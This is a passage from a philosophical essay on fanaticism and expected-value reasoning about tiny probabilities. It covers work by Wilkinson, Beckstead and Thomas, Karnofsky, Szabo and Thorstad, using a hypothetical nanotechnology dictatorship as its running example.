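Beckstead and Thomas use a raffle to challenge the idea that timidity is reasonable because a slight drop in the chance of an enormous prize is a serious loss. The raffle has a 10 per cent chance of starting a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An improved machine saves 10,000, or 999 in the 1 per cent of cases where it fails. The next one saves 100,000, or 998 if it fails. Each machine seems clearly better than the last, since it nearly always saves ten times as many people and at worst saves one fewer. After a thousand improvements, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people, or nobody if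 it fails. A timid theory might still imply that this machine is no better than the original, because the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10 to 9.9 per cent.

Recklessness leads to trouble with the St Petersburg gamble, which offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every actual prize is finite. Suppose there are two of these gambles, A and B, with independent results. Whatever prize B yields, its owner would exchange it for A. This makes A better than every possible outcome of B, yet A can't be better than B, because both gambles offer the same prizes at the same odds.

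Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar gamble for any reckless theory, including theories that reject expected value. A reckless person must therefore give up one of two very plausible principles. The first is that gamble A is better than gamble B if A is better than every possible outcome of B. The second is that A is at least as good as B if A turns out at least as well as B whatever happens. Beckstead and Thomas find every response to the paradox unpalatable, although they are not inclined to give up transitivity.

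### Multiplying the stakes

Wilkinson tries to make rejecting expected value at tiny odds harder to defend, using a principle called Scale Independence. If one gamble is at least as good as another, that should remain true when every outcome of both is multiplied by the same positive number. Wilkinson applies this principle to moral value. It would be a poor rule for money, since a person's millionth dollar usually does them less good than their first. He assumes, as Bostrom did, that value adds up across lives, a view known as totalism.

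Suppose a critic of fanaticism holds that a one-in-a-billion chance of a prize, however large, is never better than saving 1,000 people for certain. If the critic also thinks that the same chance of some prize is better than saving one person for certain, they violate Scale Independence, because multiplying the value of every outcome by 1,000 changes the ranking.

The critic could avoid this by saying that the gamble is never better than any sure benefit, however slight, but then a one-in-a-billion chance of saving the world is no better than curing one headache for certain. Wilkinson shows that there must also be two probabilities, as close together as anyone likes, such that no prize at the lower one, however large, beats a trivial benefit at the higher one. Nobody can estimate probabilities finely enough to use such a ranking.

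Scale Independence is easier to deny, and people who think value has an upper limit do deny it. Wilkinson objects that totalism has no absolute scale, so a ranking that changes with the scale must rely on something other than the value of the outcomes. Someone who rejects totalism because of its consequences in cases like these may not find this objection troubling.

### Events that nobody can affect

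A choice made today can't change what happened in ancient Egypt, so it seems absurd that the right choice could depend on how well the Egyptians lived. Wilkinson uses this idea to support Background Independence, the principle that adding the same fixed amount of value to every outcome of two gambles shouldn't change how they compare.

Beckstead and Thomas describe an extreme case in which timidity conflicts with this thought. A distant galaxy, beyond anyone's influence, may or may not contain people. One project has a tiny chance of creating some lives in our own galaxy. A rival project has a trillion times that chance of creating a trillion times as many lives, so it is obviously better. But the small project would succeed only if the distant galaxy is empty, and the rival only if it is inhabited. Only the small project, then, slightly raises the chance that either galaxy contains anyone.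 In some cases like this, a timid theory implies that no number of extra lives can make up for that slight difference.

Even critics who accept Background Independence run into a problem, because people are uncertain about events that they can't affect. Let B be the unknown value of all those events. The choice is between a sure good worth v and a gamble that pays V with probability ε. Either option brings the total value of the world to some level u if B alone is that high. The sure good also gets there if B falls short of u by no more than v. The gamble also gets there if B falls short by no more than V *and* the prize comes through. The gamble is therefore at least as likely to reach u if

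Pr(B falls short of u by v or less) ≤ ε × Pr(B falls short of u by V or less).

If B is spread widely enough and V is large enough, this holds for every level u. The gamble then gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some, so it is better by stochastic dominance, a principle that Wilkinson thinks is very hard to deny. One suitable spread is a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, whose scale (the distance from the centre within which half the probability lies) is at least v/ε. If the sure good is 1,000 lives and the odds are one in a billion, this minimum scale is 10¹² lives, roughly ten times as many people as have ever lived.

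In the final argument, the Indology Objection, Wilkinson supposes that all this uncertainty is about the Bronze Age civilization of the Indus Valley and that years of research would remove it. Whatever the research found, a critic of fanaticism who accepts Background Independence would conclude that the gamble was no better than the sure good. But before doing the research, the critic must say that the gamble *is* better, because of stochastic dominance. The critic knows that any finding would reverse this judgement, but can't reverse it until the research is done. Wilkinson finds this much more absurd than fanaticism.

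However, fanatics face a very similar problem. Someone who owns one of the two St Petersburg gambles knows that they would prefer the other whatever result they saw from their own, yet they can't prefer it beforehand. Both puzzles need an endless range of possible values, and a Cauchy distribution is so spread out that it has no expected value. We may therefore learn more from the Indology Objection about endless ranges than about tiny probabilities.

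The argument from background uncertainty might still matter in practice. Wilkinson cites the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who argues that reasonable uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets gives B roughly the right shape in many cases with odds of one in a billion, and probably in cases with much longer odds. If Tarsney is right, people who reject fanaticism must often accept such long shots anyway.

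### Taking the conclusion as a refutation

Many philosophers find fanaticism so implausible that they reject any theory that implies it. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

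This reply also weakens his own case. Minimal Trade-Offs is attractive because the trades look good at familiar odds, but the argument also applies it to probabilities such as 10⁻³⁹. If nobody's intuitions are trustworthy at those odds, they can't be used to support the last few hundred steps of the chain or to refute its conclusion.

The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people only live once. Someone who takes the same favourable bet often enough can expect an average result close to its expected value, but nobody lives long enough to rely on this at one-in-a-billion odds. Wilkinson finds the objection reasonable for choices about one's own life but weaker in ethics, because how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people.

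His reply works for some small probabilities but not for others. If eight billion people each take an independent one-in-a-billion gamble, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99.9 per cent. If the odds are 10⁻⁴⁰, all eight billion could gamble once a second for the age of the universe and the chance of even one success would still be only about one in three trillion. Wilkinson suggests that the universe may contain infinitely many decision-makers, but this adds another speculative premise. The reply also doesn't fit precautions against a world dictatorship well, because they all concern the same event and so are not independent gambles.

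Rejecting fanaticism may not be enough to escape it. Beckstead and Thomas consider someone who is unsure which moral theory is true and handles this like any other uncertainty, by maximizing expected utility. This person also prefers one option to another whenever at least one theory favours it and none opposes it. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the person's utility function is a weighted sum of the utility functions of the theories:

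u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ,

where every weight is greater than zero. If even one of the functions has no upper limit, neither does the sum. A person who gives any credence to a reckless theory must therefore be reckless too. Critics can answer that this is a good reason to handle moral uncertainty differently, for instance by following whichever theory seems most likely to be true.

### Infinite and undefined sums

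Beckstead and Thomas also argue that reckless people will let any chance of an infinite good outweigh every finite consideration. If a tiny chance of a huge finite prize is better than a sure good, the same chance of an infinite prize must be better still. But in standard arithmetic, half of infinity equals a billionth of infinity. Infinity minus infinity is also undefined, so if every action has some chance of an infinitely good result and some chance of an infinitely bad one, their expected values can't be compared.

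*Philanthropy With Infinite Stakes*, an essay on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, gives an example of how one gamble can be better than another even when both have undefined expected values. A genie is about to roll a billion-sided die. In one version of the gamble, one side leads to eternal torture and all the others to eternal reward. In the other version, the outcomes are swapped. Both expected values are undefined, but it would be ridiculous to choose between the versions by flipping a coin.

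Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, proposes a way to tell such sums apart. He represents an endless sum by the sequence of its running totals. For 1 + 1 + 1 + … the totals are 1, 2, 3, …, and he calls this infinite number ω. For 2 + 2 + 2 + … they are 2, 4, 6, …, so the sum is 2ω. These numbers belong to the hyperreals, which extend the ordinary number system to include infinite and infinitely small numbers. A 99 per cent chance of an infinite good is then worth 99 times as much as a 1 per cent chance. Finite differences still count, since adding 7 to one term of an infinite sum makes the sum larger by exactly 7.

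Ord accepts that some sums, such as 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, remain indeterminate. The running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2, and so on, swinging ever more widely between positive and negative. Whether the result is positive depends on an arbitrary choice in constructing the hyperreals. An action with a chance of ever greater benefits and ever greater harms could have an expected value of this kind.

Ord argues that because these methods exist, infinite cases are a poor reason to put an upper limit on value. This removes one motive for timidity, but it doesn't make infinity obsession any more appealing, since even a tiny fraction of ω is greater than every finite number.

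The practical conclusions may be less strange than the theory. *Philanthropy With Infinite Stakes* compares four uses for donations if only infinite value matters: ordinary charity, religious evangelism, research on preventing astronomical amounts of suffering, and work to reduce existential risk. Ordinary charity might do infinite good if, for example, the universe repeats itself forever, but this would multiply the value of every other good deed too. The essay favours reducing existential risk and helping future people become wiser and more cooperative, because people in the future will know more about how to bring about infinite value. By that reasoning, a permanent dictatorship that prevented people from learning more would be almost as bad as extinction.

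Many people concerned about the long-term future already support something close to this, but the essay reaches it without the hyperreal calculation, mostly by treating infinity as a very large finite number. Beckstead and Thomas agree that the best actions for finite and infinite value may overlap at present, but the reasons trouble them, since the main point of not smoking might become the chance of living until someone discovers how to provide infinite value. They also imagine a future society that is nearly certain infinite value is impossible. If its members were obsessed with infinity, they would probably spend almost everything looking for it when they could have built a utopia, and they might never be certain enough to stop.

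### A one-in-a-billion dictatorship

Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that someone uses advanced nanotechnology to set up a lasting world dictatorship, and that this would destroy the value of 10¹⁶ future lives. The expected loss is 10⁷ lives. A precaution that removes 1% of the risk would save 10⁵ lives in expectation. Saving that many through ordinary charity, at $3,000 each, would cost $300 million. If the precaution costs $100 million, someone who follows expected value should prefer it to ordinary charity.

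But, as with the satirist's request for $20 million, they have to fund it only if no other use of the money has a higher expected value. The precaution reduces the risk of losing the future by 10⁻¹¹, while Bostrom's example was a reduction of 10⁻⁸. If spending $100 million on preventing pandemics reduced the risk by as much as in Bostrom's example, it would do a thousand times as much expected good.

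Fanaticism on its own requires even less. It implies that *some* prize is large enough to justify a one-in-a-billion gamble, but 10¹⁶ lives may not be. Wilkinson notes that for any particular finite value, some probability is generally low enough to ignore. At each step in the chain of trades, someone who maximizes expected value will accept a probability one-tenth lower for just over 11 per cent more lives. A more cautious person might insist that the prize at least double each time. They would still be a fanatic, because the prize could in principle keep doubling forever. But if they start with one certain rescue, the prize passes 10¹⁶ lives when the odds are still about 1 in 300, and 10⁵² lives when they are about 1 in 80 million. This person would not give up one certain rescue for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving either number of lives.

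The case for the precaution is stronger if life under the regime would be worse than no life at all. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, defines fanaticism to cover disasters too, so that however bad an outcome is, a tiny chance of something terrible enough is worse. Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is especially hard to defend here, because extra years of misery don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

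None of these arguments, including Wilkinson's, provides the one-in-a-billion estimate, and the value of the precaution depends on it. If the true figure is one in a trillion, the precaution saves 100 expected lives and is worth only $300,000 at the price ordinary charities pay to save a life. If it is one in a million, the precaution is worth $300 billion.

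## The case that the estimates are too fragile to multiply

There is no record of lasting world dictatorships from which to estimate how often they occur, so any probability given to one is a judgement. Some critics accept multiplying probability by value in a lottery, where the odds are known, but think the product means very little when one of the numbers could be wrong by a factor of a million.

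### Pascal's scams

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for early work on digital contracts, made this complaint in *Pascal's scams*, a July 2012 blog post. He uses the term for any movement that asks people to hope for or worry about a very improbable outcome with enormous consequences. He starts with a bet that looks reasonable, in which a risk-neutral person should be willing to spend up to $1 million of effort on a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1 billion. But he argues that outside lotteries, a low probability almost always reflects poor evidence, and that this causes three problems.

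With poor evidence, there is usually no feasible way to distinguish a probability of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a billion. In Szabo's example, that difference would reduce the effort worth making from $1 million to $1.

The consequences are as uncertain as the probability. People with little information can easily notice only the good results of a plan, or only the bad ones, and the steps they take to avoid a dystopia could bring it about.

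Better information is also hard to get. Either believers can't propose an experiment that would greatly lower their estimate of the probability or the stakes, or the experiment would cost too much, or the result would arrive after they decided to act.

Szabo adds that the less evidence a scenario needs, the more scenarios people can invent, so they never run out of things to worry about. He advises anyone who can't gather the information or suggest the experiment to stop speculating and study what has happened instead. Nine days later he published a list of possible examples, including Drexler's nanotechnology, suitcase nuclear bombs, space colonies, and droughts and floods caused by global warming. Droughts and floods don't belong on the list because, unlike a world dictatorship, they have happened many times and scientists have long records of them.

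Even a mundane risk can be too unlikely to measure directly. When Australian officials assessed imports of New Zealand apples, they had to estimate how likely a discarded apple was to infect a local plant with fire blight, a bacterial disease. They believed the probability was around one in a million. A reliable experiment would have needed several million trials, so they relied on expert judgement. A 1998 report recommended against the imports, and a 2006 report recommended allowing them under strict conditions.

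### Probabilities of low weight

Szabo took the term "low-weight probabilities" from the philosopher and mathematician James Franklin. The idea goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who used "weight" to mean the amount of evidence behind a probability. Franklin (2001), in *Resurrecting Logical Probability*, explains it with two coins. Both look symmetrical, but one has come up heads in about 500 of 1,000 throws, while the other has no record of throws. The probability of heads on the next throw is 1/2 for both, but that figure has much more weight for the first coin.

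New evidence changes the probability much more for the second coin than for the first. Suppose each coin now comes up heads ten times in a row. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of heads as (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n throws. By this rule, the probability rises from 50 to 50.5 per cent for the first coin and to about 92 per cent for the second. The rule overstates the second figure because it ignores how rare badly biased coins are. A low-weight probability is one that, in the words Szabo quotes, "a small amount of further evidence would substantially change".

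Szabo also claims that new evidence is as likely to divide such a probability by some factor as to multiply it by the same factor. This can't be right for anyone whose beliefs are consistent. If further research were equally likely to raise a probability of 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 or lower it to 1 in a billion, the average result would be about 1 in 2,000. A person who expects to believe 1 in 2,000 on average after the research should believe it already. An estimate of 1 in a million is consistent only if the research is 1,000 times more likely to lower it than to raise it.

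The same arithmetic weakens Szabo's first problem. Someone who can't tell whether a probability is 1 in 1,000 or one in a billion, and thinks the two are equally likely, should bet as though it were 1 in 2,000. The chance of winning $1 billion is then worth $500,000, half of what it is worth at 1 in 1,000. Poor evidence greatly reduces the bet's value only if the lower figure is much more likely to be right. Szabo does give a reason to favor the lower figure, that human imagination and bias tend to inflate these probabilities, but he doesn't say by how much.

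### Karnofsky's adjustment

*Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)*, Karnofsky's 2011 post, offers a way to judge how much to distrust an estimate. He compares a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second restaurant more. A beer-ranking website accounts for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66, its overall average, to each beer's real ones. Scored this way, the first restaurant would get 3.97 and the second 4.70.

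Estimates of how much good a donation does don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky uses a statistical model instead. Let v be the true value of an action. Before seeing an estimate of v, a donor has a rough idea of what actions of this kind achieve. Karnofsky models this idea, called the prior, as a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s. The estimate x equals v plus a random error, which is also normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation d. The estimate is therefore unbiased, and it is as likely to be too low as too high.

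Bayes's rule multiplies the two curves, so the probability of each possible v is proportional to

exp[−(v − m)²/2s²] × exp[−(x − v)²/2d²].

The product is another bell curve. Its mean is at its peak, where the slope of the exponent is zero:

(m − v)/s² + (x − v)/d² = 0.

Solving for v gives the adjusted value:

v = (m × d² + x × s²)/(s² + d²).

This is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation), so a noisier estimate counts for less.

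Suppose that experience suggests a mean of 1 and a spread of 1, and someone claims that a project is worth a million, with an error of a million. The adjusted value is

(1 × 10¹² + 10⁶ × 1)/(1 + 10¹²) ≈ 1.000001.

The claim has made almost no difference. The estimate would have to be far more precise to have much effect:

| Estimate | Error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.000001 |
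| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 500,000 |

When the error is always as large as the estimate, raising the estimate eventually lowers the adjusted value. With this prior, the adjusted value peaks at about 1.21, when the estimate is roughly 2.4, and then falls back towards 1 as the estimate grows. Karnofsky's own example has a prior mean of zero, which makes the adjusted value x/(x² + 1) for an estimate of x, or just under 1/x when x is large. A Pascal's mugger who threatens to harm a hundred people then deserves less attention than one who threatens to harm one person.

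Karnofsky contrasts this with a more common way of being cautious, assuming that the estimate has a 99.99 per cent chance of being completely wrong. Even that discount leaves the million-point project with an expected value of 100, and a large enough claim can overcome any fixed discount.

The adjustment also corrects for a selection effect known as the optimizer's curse, as Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out. Suppose a hundred projects are each worth exactly 1, and each has an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 1. The highest estimate will be about 3.5 on average. A donor who always funds the project with the highest estimate will be disappointed nearly every time, most of all in fields where the errors are largest.

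### How much the prior decides

The longest reply to Karnofsky is a post on the forum LessWrong, *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*. It accepts that people should adjust noisy estimates but argues that the adjustment is not enough to make work on existential risk a bad use of money.

One of its objections is that the adjustment may count the same scepticism twice. Karnofsky's formula assumes that the estimate is a raw measurement. If the people who produced the estimate lowered it because their first result looked too good to be true, they have already applied a prior, and a donor who applies another is correcting the estimate a second time.

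The main objection is to the shape of the prior, a bell curve, which falls very quickly as you move away from the mean. With a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, a value of 10 is about 10²² times less likely than a value of 0. A value of a million, the estimate in the example above, is less likely than a value of 1 by a factor with about 217 billion digits. No evidence that a donor could realistically obtain would overcome that. The estimate changed nothing because the prior had already ruled out a very valuable project.

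The post gives a simpler example in which Karnofsky's reasoning works. An invention has a 0.4999 probability of being worthless, a 0.5 probability of being worth 1, and a 0.0001 probability of being worth 100. The possibility that it is worth 1 contributes 0.5 to the expected value, while the possibility that it is worth 100 contributes only 0.01. An analyst who is right half the time, and otherwise picks an answer at random, reports that the invention is worth 100. This report is four times as likely if the invention is worth 100 as if it is not. The ratio of the two contributions therefore changes from 50:1 to 50:4, so the smaller value still contributes more.

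But the result depends on how much the spectacular outcome is worth. If it were worth 10,000 at the same odds, it would contribute 1 to the expected value before the report and eight times as much as the modest outcome afterwards. Karnofsky's conclusion holds when the probability of large values falls faster than the values grow. A bell curve guarantees this, but a prior with heavier tails may not.

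A log-normal prior is a natural alternative. It puts the bell curve on the logarithm of the value, so ten times better than usual is as likely as ten times worse. Karnofsky had said his analysis could be extended to this case. The LessWrong post points out that the extension changes the answer, because the average of a log-normal distribution is higher than its midpoint. If the natural logarithm has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the midpoint is 1 but the average is about 1.65.

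The difference can be enormous. Suppose the typical project is worth 1, with a spread of a factor of ten in either direction, and someone estimates that a project is worth a million. If the error is also a factor of ten, the adjusted median is 1,000, halfway between 1 and a million on a logarithmic scale, and the expected value is about 3,800. If the error is a factor of a thousand, the expected value is only about 43, compared with 14 before the estimate. Karnofsky is therefore right that a rough estimate deserves a huge cut, but the expected value is still well above the prior average, whereas under the bell curve the two were indistinguishable.

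Karnofsky and his critics agreed on more than the exchange suggests. In the comments on his post, Ord accepted that estimates should be pulled towards a prior, though he thought neither a normal nor a log-normal curve was right for Pascal's mugging. Ord also complained that the post confused the goal of maximizing expected value with one method of calculating it. Karnofsky agreed that he was objecting only to the method, and said he too tried to do as much expected good as possible. Dario Amodei, who derived the formula for Karnofsky and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, thought expected value was fine as a goal but that writing down explicit probabilities and payoffs was often misleading in practice. The LessWrong post grants that priors much less extreme than the bell curve can justify a large adjustment, as Karnofsky had said. They still disagreed about whether the adjustment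 could be large enough.

The post uses asteroids to show that it isn't. An impact as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once in a hundred million years, so the risk is about one in a million per century. Astronomers spent roughly $100 million to rule out an imminent impact of this size. By the post's rough calculation, each $10,000 saved one existing life and a 10⁻¹⁰ share of humanity's future. If the future holds 10¹⁶ lives, that share is a million lives. The same $10,000 spent on international aid would save ten lives, assuming, as the post does, that saving a life costs $1,000. The asteroid programme would still be the better choice if its estimate had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right.

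The asteroid case is unusually favourable because craters and telescopes provide evidence about how often impacts happen. No comparable evidence supports an estimate for a lasting dictatorship, so a donor has less reason to think that the estimate's chance of being right is as high as 1 in 100,000. But the donor also can't show that the chance is lower. The answer depends on the prior, which is itself a low-weight judgement. Even the beer website's rankings changed dramatically when it once changed the strength of its prior.

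### 10⁻¹⁷ or 10⁻⁶⁶

In August 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews wrote for Vox about a conference of effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. He was worried by those who defended donations to AI safety with Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² future lives. Matthews asked what would follow if a $1,000 donation cut the chance of doom by 10⁻¹⁷, and what would follow if it cut it by only 10⁻⁶⁶:

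10⁵² × 10⁻¹⁷ = 10³⁵ lives;

10⁵² × 10⁻⁶⁶ = 10⁻¹⁴ lives.

The donation is either the best purchase in history or useless. Matthews did not believe that anyone understood the risks precisely enough to know which, and he thought the argument for donating worked only if someone did.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied the same month in *Stop Adding Zeroes*. He objected that people write down numbers like 10⁻⁶⁶ without noticing how much confidence they express. Each zero they add is a claim to be ten times as sure. Someone who buys one ticket in each of seven lotteries, all with odds of 1 in 300 million, has a better chance than 10⁻⁶⁶ of winning all seven.

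A rough calculation that starts from total spending also makes 10⁻⁶⁶ look strange. Suppose the world spends $10 billion on preventing a catastrophe and reduces its probability by only one in a million. If each dollar contributes equally, $1,000 reduces it by 10⁻¹³. Anyone who prefers 10⁻⁶⁶ has to explain why the effect would be smaller by another 53 factors of ten. A commenter on *[LINK] Nick Szabo*, a LessWrong thread about Pascal's scams, argues that people can be nearly certain a perpetual motion machine will fail because they know the physical laws that forbid it, but they have no such knowledge about a problem that is merely unexplored. The size of the consequences is not evidence that nobody can influence them.

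Alexander is right that a tiny number is not a neutral way to express ignorance. But that isn't evidence for 10⁻¹⁷, or for the 10⁻¹³ above, which depends on a made-up figure of one in a million.

Matthews's claim that donors need to tell the two figures apart is also too strong. At $3,000 a life, $1,000 given to an ordinary charity saves a third of a life. A donor who thinks 10⁻¹⁷ has a one-in-a-billion chance of being right, and that the figure is otherwise 10⁻⁶⁶, still expects the same amount given to reduce existential risk to save 10²⁶ lives. A person who follows expected value would therefore choose the second donation despite being uncertain about the exponent, so long as 10⁵² stays in the calculation and the donation is no more likely to do harm than good. The objection would be much stronger if it also applied to the estimate of 10⁵² lives at stake.

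### The value of one century

The philosopher David Thorstad made that case in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Many people who want to prevent existential catastrophe also believe the risk is high. Thorstad showed that, on simple assumptions, a high risk does not make prevention more valuable.

Suppose that every century humanity survives is worth the same amount, V, and that the risk of catastrophe is r in every century. If humanity gets through the present century, the expected value of the present century and everything after it is

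V + (1 − r)V + (1 − r)²V + … = V/r.

Now suppose that a precaution cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged. It raises the probability of getting through the century by f × r, so the gain is

f × r × V/r = f × V.

When the risk per century is high, there is more danger to remove, but the future that the precaution protects is shorter by the same factor, so the risk cancels out. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether the risk is 1 per cent or 50 per cent, and eliminating it is worth only one century.

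At a constant risk of 10 per cent per century, V/r is 10¹⁰ lives, so the 10⁻⁸ reduction in risk in Bostrom's cautious calculation is worth a hundred lives instead of a hundred million. For the asteroid programme, a 10⁻¹⁰ share of the future is now one life, so each $10,000 saves about two people, counting the one already alive. The programme therefore costs about $5,000 per life saved, which is more than the aid charity costs.

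Assuming that later centuries are worth more helps a little. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, the gain rises from f × V to f × V/r. When the risk r is 10 per cent, the gain is ten times as large, but still far less than the value of ten million centuries.

The more powerful reply is that the danger is temporary, so the risk won't stay constant. Let the risk be r for n centuries, including this one, and a lower figure q in every century after that. When q is small, the gain is approximately

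f × r × (1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹ × V/q,

plus up to f × V for the dangerous centuries themselves. With r at 10 per cent, eliminating this century's risk has the following value, measured in centuries:

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1 in 1,000 per century | Later risk of 1 in a million per century |
|---|---|---|
| This century only | 100 | 100,000 |
| 10 centuries | 39 | 39,000 |
| 50 centuries | 1.6 | 570 |
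| 100 centuries | 1 | 4 |

Prevention can have enormous value, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad doubts that the usual arguments are strong enough to justify expecting such a drop in risk.

Defenders can point out that our species has existed for about 3,000 centuries, and that at a constant risk of 10 per cent per century it would have had only about a 10⁻¹³⁷ chance of lasting so long. The risk must have been much lower for nearly all of that time. Anyone who thinks it is 10 per cent now already believes that it has changed sharply once, so a second change should not seem outlandish. That seems right, but new weapons explain why the risk would have gone up, and a future fall needs its own explanation. We also cannot tell from history whether the later risk would be one in a thousand or one in a million, and the value of a precaution differs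 by a factor of a thousand between them.

The stakes are therefore uncertain in much the same way as the probability, but that doesn't make them small. A person who gives a 1 per cent chance to the most favourable case in the table, and otherwise expects constant risk, should still value eliminating this century's risk at about 1,000 centuries. As with Matthews's exponents, the most favourable case dominates the average, so the result depends almost entirely on the probability given to that case.

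### What to do with a fragile estimate

Some of the fragility comes from careless work. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (2024) examines 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard. Beard, Rowe and Fox found that researchers often keep citing figures from poorly applied methods when more rigorous estimates exist. They want researchers to be more critical about the methods they choose and the numbers they repeat.

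Better methods won't always help, because sometimes there is hardly any evidence to apply them to. For example, Ord estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of an existential catastrophe from natural pandemics within a century. He took the fossil record as evidence that the risk used to be below 1 in 2,000 per century, but acknowledged that modern conditions might have raised or lowered it. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* objects that he never gives a meaningful argument for the 1 in 10,000 figure. A reader can accept the historical limit and still have no idea how much weight to give his estimate.

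A modest response is to keep using such numbers without treating them as decisive. Banks and their regulators have done this for the risk of rare disasters such as massive internal fraud. Under the international Basel II rules, a bank modelled its possible losses, often from very few cases, to work out how much money to hold in reserve. The bank wanted a low figure and the regulator wanted a safe one, so they used the model as a starting point and argued over individual cases and assumptions. Franklin has recommended a similar approach to other extreme risks. But it requires someone on each side who will lose if the number is wrong, and future generations can't take part in the argument.

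*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and argues that governments should set aside forecasts of human extinction from AI, although it acknowledges that concrete evidence may come too late. But a government that ignores the forecasts still has to decide how much to spend on prevention, and spending nothing could also turn out to be a mistake.

Others would give a fragile estimate less weight. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that when two actions have the same estimated probability of success, people should be more hesitant about the one backed by weaker reasoning. This matches how most people feel about the two coins. But the probability may already include the doubt. If an analyst has lowered a figure from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million because the reasoning is weak, lowering it again for the same reason is a mistake. Karnofsky's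 formula avoids this by separating the prior from the error, but someone has to be able to specify both. He admitted that this usually isn't possible with charities, and that he trusted his intuitions more than the model.

Fragility can also be a reason to investigate further, and expected value can be used to work out how much the research is worth. Karnofsky complained that people who take expected value literally have no reason to investigate an action once its estimate is high enough, but that applies to people who look only at the estimate. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the $100 million precaution against a dictatorship is worth $300 billion and a 99 per cent chance that it is worth $300,000. On average it is worth about $3 billion, so without further information the donor should buy it. A study that could reliably tell the two cases apart would have a 99 per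 cent chance of saving the donor nearly $100 million, so it would be worth paying up to about $99 million for it. Such a study is likely to be worth more when the estimate is more fragile.

The study has to be possible, though, and its results have to arrive in time. Szabo thinks believers in these scenarios can't offer such a study. In the scenario of a dictator with nanotechnology, chemists can test whether a machine can place atoms where its designers want them, but no experiment could show whether a regime that used such machines would last for a million years.

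## The case that untestable scenarios should not count, tried on nanotechnology

In *Falsifiable design* (2007), five years before he complained about Pascal's scams, Szabo argued that people should give a future technology no weight in important decisions unless its designers list their main uncertainties and describe experiments that would reduce them. Under this rule, the designers don't have to build anything, but they do have to explain how someone could find out that the idea won't work. Drexler's nanotechnology was one of Szabo's main examples, and laboratory results from 2026 now offer a way to judge the rule.

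Futurists usually judge a design by whether it is consistent with known physical law, a test Szabo thought "woefully insufficient" in most fields. The test is enough in computer science, where a mathematical proof settles the question, and in very simple physics, such as calculating a spacecraft's orbit. Scaling up an existing rocket adds only a little uncertainty, so people could be fairly confident in the Apollo programme well in advance. Once a design needs new materials or new chemical reactions, consistency with physical law is much weaker evidence that it will work.

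Working scientists and engineers, by contrast, tend to ignore theories they can't test soon and machines they can't build soon. Szabo considered this healthy in ordinary research, but governments that plan for climate change over centuries have to make assumptions about what people will be able to build.

### Patents for things nobody can build

To get a patent, an inventor has to describe the invention well enough for another engineer to build a working version. Lawyers call this requirement enablement. Building it may be expensive, but it can't take so much experimentation that it becomes a research project. Inventors can give less detail in predictable fields such as software and mechanical engineering than in chemistry or biology.

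Drexler's proposal fails this test, since nobody can build an assembler from *Nanosystems*, his 1992 technical book. Szabo suggested a weaker requirement for technologies that are still theoretical, which is that the description only has to be good enough to start a research project. The experiments would then either lead towards a working invention or show that the technology probably can't work as proposed, ideally before anyone has spent much on it. Szabo meant this as a thought experiment and wasn't asking for a new kind of legal right.

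Some designs can't meet even this requirement. The designers may be unable to imagine a test or refuse to admit any uncertainty, or the test may depend on breakthroughs not yet made. Szabo treated all these cases alike and called the designs "entertaining science fiction". That is harsh on a designer whose idea is ahead of its time, but he wanted to protect decisions, and they are just as poorly informed whatever the reason for the missing evidence.

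This argument counts less against Drexler's proposal than one might expect. In a comment below the post, Szabo wrote that the proposal might be less uncertain than many plans for renewable energy, because it involves "mostly one big chemical uncertainty". That uncertainty is about mechanosynthesis, the use of mechanical force to push reactive atoms or molecules together at a chosen spot. In ordinary chemistry, they collide at random in a liquid or gas. The rest of the proposal is mechanical and software engineering, where predictions are more reliable.

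Thirteen years earlier, Szabo (1994) had questioned whether an assembler could copy itself at all. It would have to make all its own parts, including the parts that make the parts. In *Nanotechnology, Self-Reproduction & Agile Manufacturing*, Szabo warned that the machinery needed to supply the last 1 per cent of parts might itself need more new parts than it supplied. There might be no arrangement of, say, 10 million carbon atoms that can copy itself. Even a bacterium, with its thousands of chemical reactions, depends on other organisms for food. Engineers might therefore end up with very fast molecular robots that make one class of products but can't reproduce, which would be a problem for a would-be dictator who needs factories that build factories.

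### Exploratory engineering

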